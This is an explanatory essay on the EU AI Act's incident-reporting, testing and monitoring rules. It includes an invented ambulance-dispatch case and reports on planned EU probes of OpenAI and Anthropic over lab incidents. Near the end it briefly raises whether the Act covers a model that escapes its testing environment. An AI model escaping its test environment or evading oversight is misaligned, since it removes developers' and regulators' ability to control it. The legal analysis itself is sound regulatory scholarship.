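The rules on monitoring plans and incident reports were not postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for reporting. But these rules apply only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define high risk do not apply yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the main requirements take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Few if any providers will therefore have to report an incident before December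 2027, except during official tests.

The exemption could last for years. Suppose a company launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it. The company can keep selling the tool to private employers, including new customers, without a monitoring plan. Recruiters may stop reading the applications the tool rejects. This would change the tool's effects but not its design, so the exemption would continue.

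### Testing on real people before release

*Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market. A national authority must first approve the provider's plan, which describes the test's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority in advance.

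Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* requires providers to obtain participants' informed consent after explaining the test's aims, its duration and any inconvenience it may cause. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason, though an applicant who badly wants the job may not feel free to.

It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For example, an employer testing a recruitment tool can reconsider a rejected applicant, but only while the job is still open. This condition does not cover the system's effects on the people who work with it. If using the tool during the test makes recruiters worse at judging applications without it, reconsidering every applicant will not restore their skill.

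The 2026 amendment lets member states allow similar tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. It carries over conditions from Article 60, but not the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible, perhaps because some decisions, such as when a car brakes, cannot be undone after a collision.

The Act defines these tests as a way to gather reliable data and check that a system meets the legal requirements. It does not require a comparison group. A provider could therefore complete an approved test without learning whether the tool improves recruiters' judgements of applicants.

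In a regulatory sandbox, the provider and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before release, and the authority gives guidance. The plan may include a real-world test. Sandboxes are also open to systems that are not high-risk. A provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but remains liable for damage to others.

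The *EU AI Act* lets the authority waive two of Article 60's conditions inside a sandbox: the time limit and the special protection of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Waiving the time limit could be useful, because a slow loss of skill may take more than a year to appear. The reason a test would need to waive the protection of vulnerable people is less clear.

### Monitoring after release

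Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers may supply some of the data. The provider must describe its approach in a monitoring plan. Under the amendment, the European Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for these plans by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a standard template as originally planned. This lets providers adapt monitoring to their own products, but will make it harder for authorities to compare the results.

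A monitoring plan could cover users' behaviour. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. A provider could check this by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch. But Article 14 sets no minimum, so a provider might argue that a warning in the instructions is enough. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers received such a warning and still missed most of the silent defects.

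Article 73 covers serious incidents. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which includes harm that a system causes indirectly, for instance by misleading the person who makes the decision. The time limits for reporting in the European Commission's *Article 73* run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

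| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are upper limits. A provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that the system probably contributed to the incident or, if someone has died, as soon as it suspects that the system contributed.

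### An invented incident

In 2028 an ambulance service uses an AI that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A caller describes a heart attack in unusual words, the AI ranks the call as minor, the dispatcher agrees, and the patient dies.

- On 1 March the service reviews the call, suspects that the AI contributed to the death and tells the provider.
- On 3 March the provider sends the national authority a short report. It has until 11 March at the latest, and it may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.
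- By 10 March, seven days after receiving the report, the authority must take appropriate measures. It might tell every ambulance service with this AI to have a person reassess the calls ranked as minor. It also informs the Commission.
- The provider investigates the cause and assesses the risk of further deaths. It must not alter the AI in a way that could hide the cause before it has told the authority.
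- The provider finds that the AI underrates callers who speak haltingly. It retrains the AI, tests it and sends the new version to every customer. If it could not correct the fault, it would have to withdraw the AI, and the authority could order this if the provider refused.

The investigation might instead find that the AI makes no more errors than its documentation states, but that dispatchers have stopped catching them. The death would still be a serious incident, because the AI contributed to it indirectly. New software alone would not solve the problem. The service would have to change how dispatchers work, for example by having them judge each call before they see the AI's ranking.

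If the AI were a medical device, the AI Act would require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device laws have their own system for reporting injuries and deaths.

### General-purpose models

Most uses of a chatbot such as ChatGPT are not high-risk, but the model behind it falls under separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These risks include harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing,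 which should make providers more willing to file one.

A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. Under the code, providers should keep gathering evidence after release, for example from user feedback, reporting channels and independent evaluators. The time limits for reporting incidents range from 2 to 15 days, and incidents include serious harm to mental health. Providers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

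The code would therefore call for a report if a provider found that its model had probably contributed to a user's mental health crisis, but not if a million users each became slightly lonelier. The duty to assess systemic risks might cover the second harm, because that duty applies even without an incident and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health. But loneliness and emotional reliance are not among the risks that the code lists for every provider to assess, so whether they are assessed depends largely on the provider's choice.

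Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The July amendment added to the office's workload by giving it sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

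### The planned investigations and the research exemption

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about incidents during the companies' own testing that summer. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

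Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a defence. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. Article 2(8), reproduced by ETO, excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot punish what happens in such tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports their conclusion, because it leaves out models that companies use only for research before release.

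People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 best supports this view, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if the duty covered nothing that happens before release.

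Article 2(8) also states that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. This probably does not help the Commission when a model reaches the outside world by accident, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, with the aim of gathering data. However, the exemption would not cover tests of a model that was already on the market.

The text therefore favours the companies on whether the Act applies to a pre-release test itself. The Commission has a better case for arguing that a company that later sold the model should have assessed the risks of developing it. The Court of Justice of the European Union may have to decide.

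The outcome matters for staged rollouts because developers often give a new model to their own staff first. If the exemption covers that stage, the Act's duties will begin only with the first outside users. One argument against this reading is that the Act treats a provider's own use of a system in the EU, for its intended purpose, as putting it into service, which ends the exemption. Employees' daily use of a new coding agent might meet that test in Europe, but it would not in California.

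### Slow harm and the burden on providers

The current rules rely on incident reports because authorities can investigate incidents. A death, for example, has a date, a victim and records. The reporting deadline prevents the provider from waiting until it is certain of the cause. Authorities can also combine reports from many places, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim of reporting as an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns. If providers had to report every change in users' habits, the important cases would be hard to find.

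Companies object that even the present duties cost too much, especially for small firms, which have far fewer staff than large ones to write the same kinds of documents. The EU has accepted part of this argument. It simplified the paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and relaxed the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their employees knew enough about AI, but now they must only take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. This saves money but weakens one of the few rules that directly concern how people use AI.

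The opposite objection is that incident reports miss slow harm. Suppose that after three years with the AI, dispatchers question callers less thoroughly, and the number of urgent calls they misjudge rises from 100 to 120 a year. The records do not show which 20 calls are the extra ones. If the AI has not also prevented some errors, the chance that it contributed to any particular one of the 120 is

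(120 − 100) / 120 ≈ 17%.

A provider that examined each error separately could honestly conclude every time that its AI was probably not responsible. The chance that the AI caused a given error exceeds one half only if the AI more than doubles the number of errors. Deskilling often causes a smaller increase in errors of a familiar kind. Changes in habits or attachments may not produce anything that looks like an error.

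A provider could find the pattern by combining data from its customers. A rise from 100 to 120 in one ambulance service could easily be due to chance, but a rise from 1,000 to 1,200 across ten similar services almost certainly could not. The provider would still need data from services without the AI to rule out other causes, such as a growing number of calls. The EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in incidents that are not individually serious. The AI Act has no such rule for other high-risk systems. Adding one would burden providers less than requiring them to report each minor case, since they would report only when the numbers rose.

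Such a rule would work only if someone had counted the errors before the AI was introduced. The postponement makes this less likely, because many organisations will have used these systems for years by December 2027. Without a new law, the Commission could use its guidance on monitoring plans to recommend that deployers record how well their staff perform unaided before switching a system on. This advice would help more if the Commission published it well before the September 2027 deadline.
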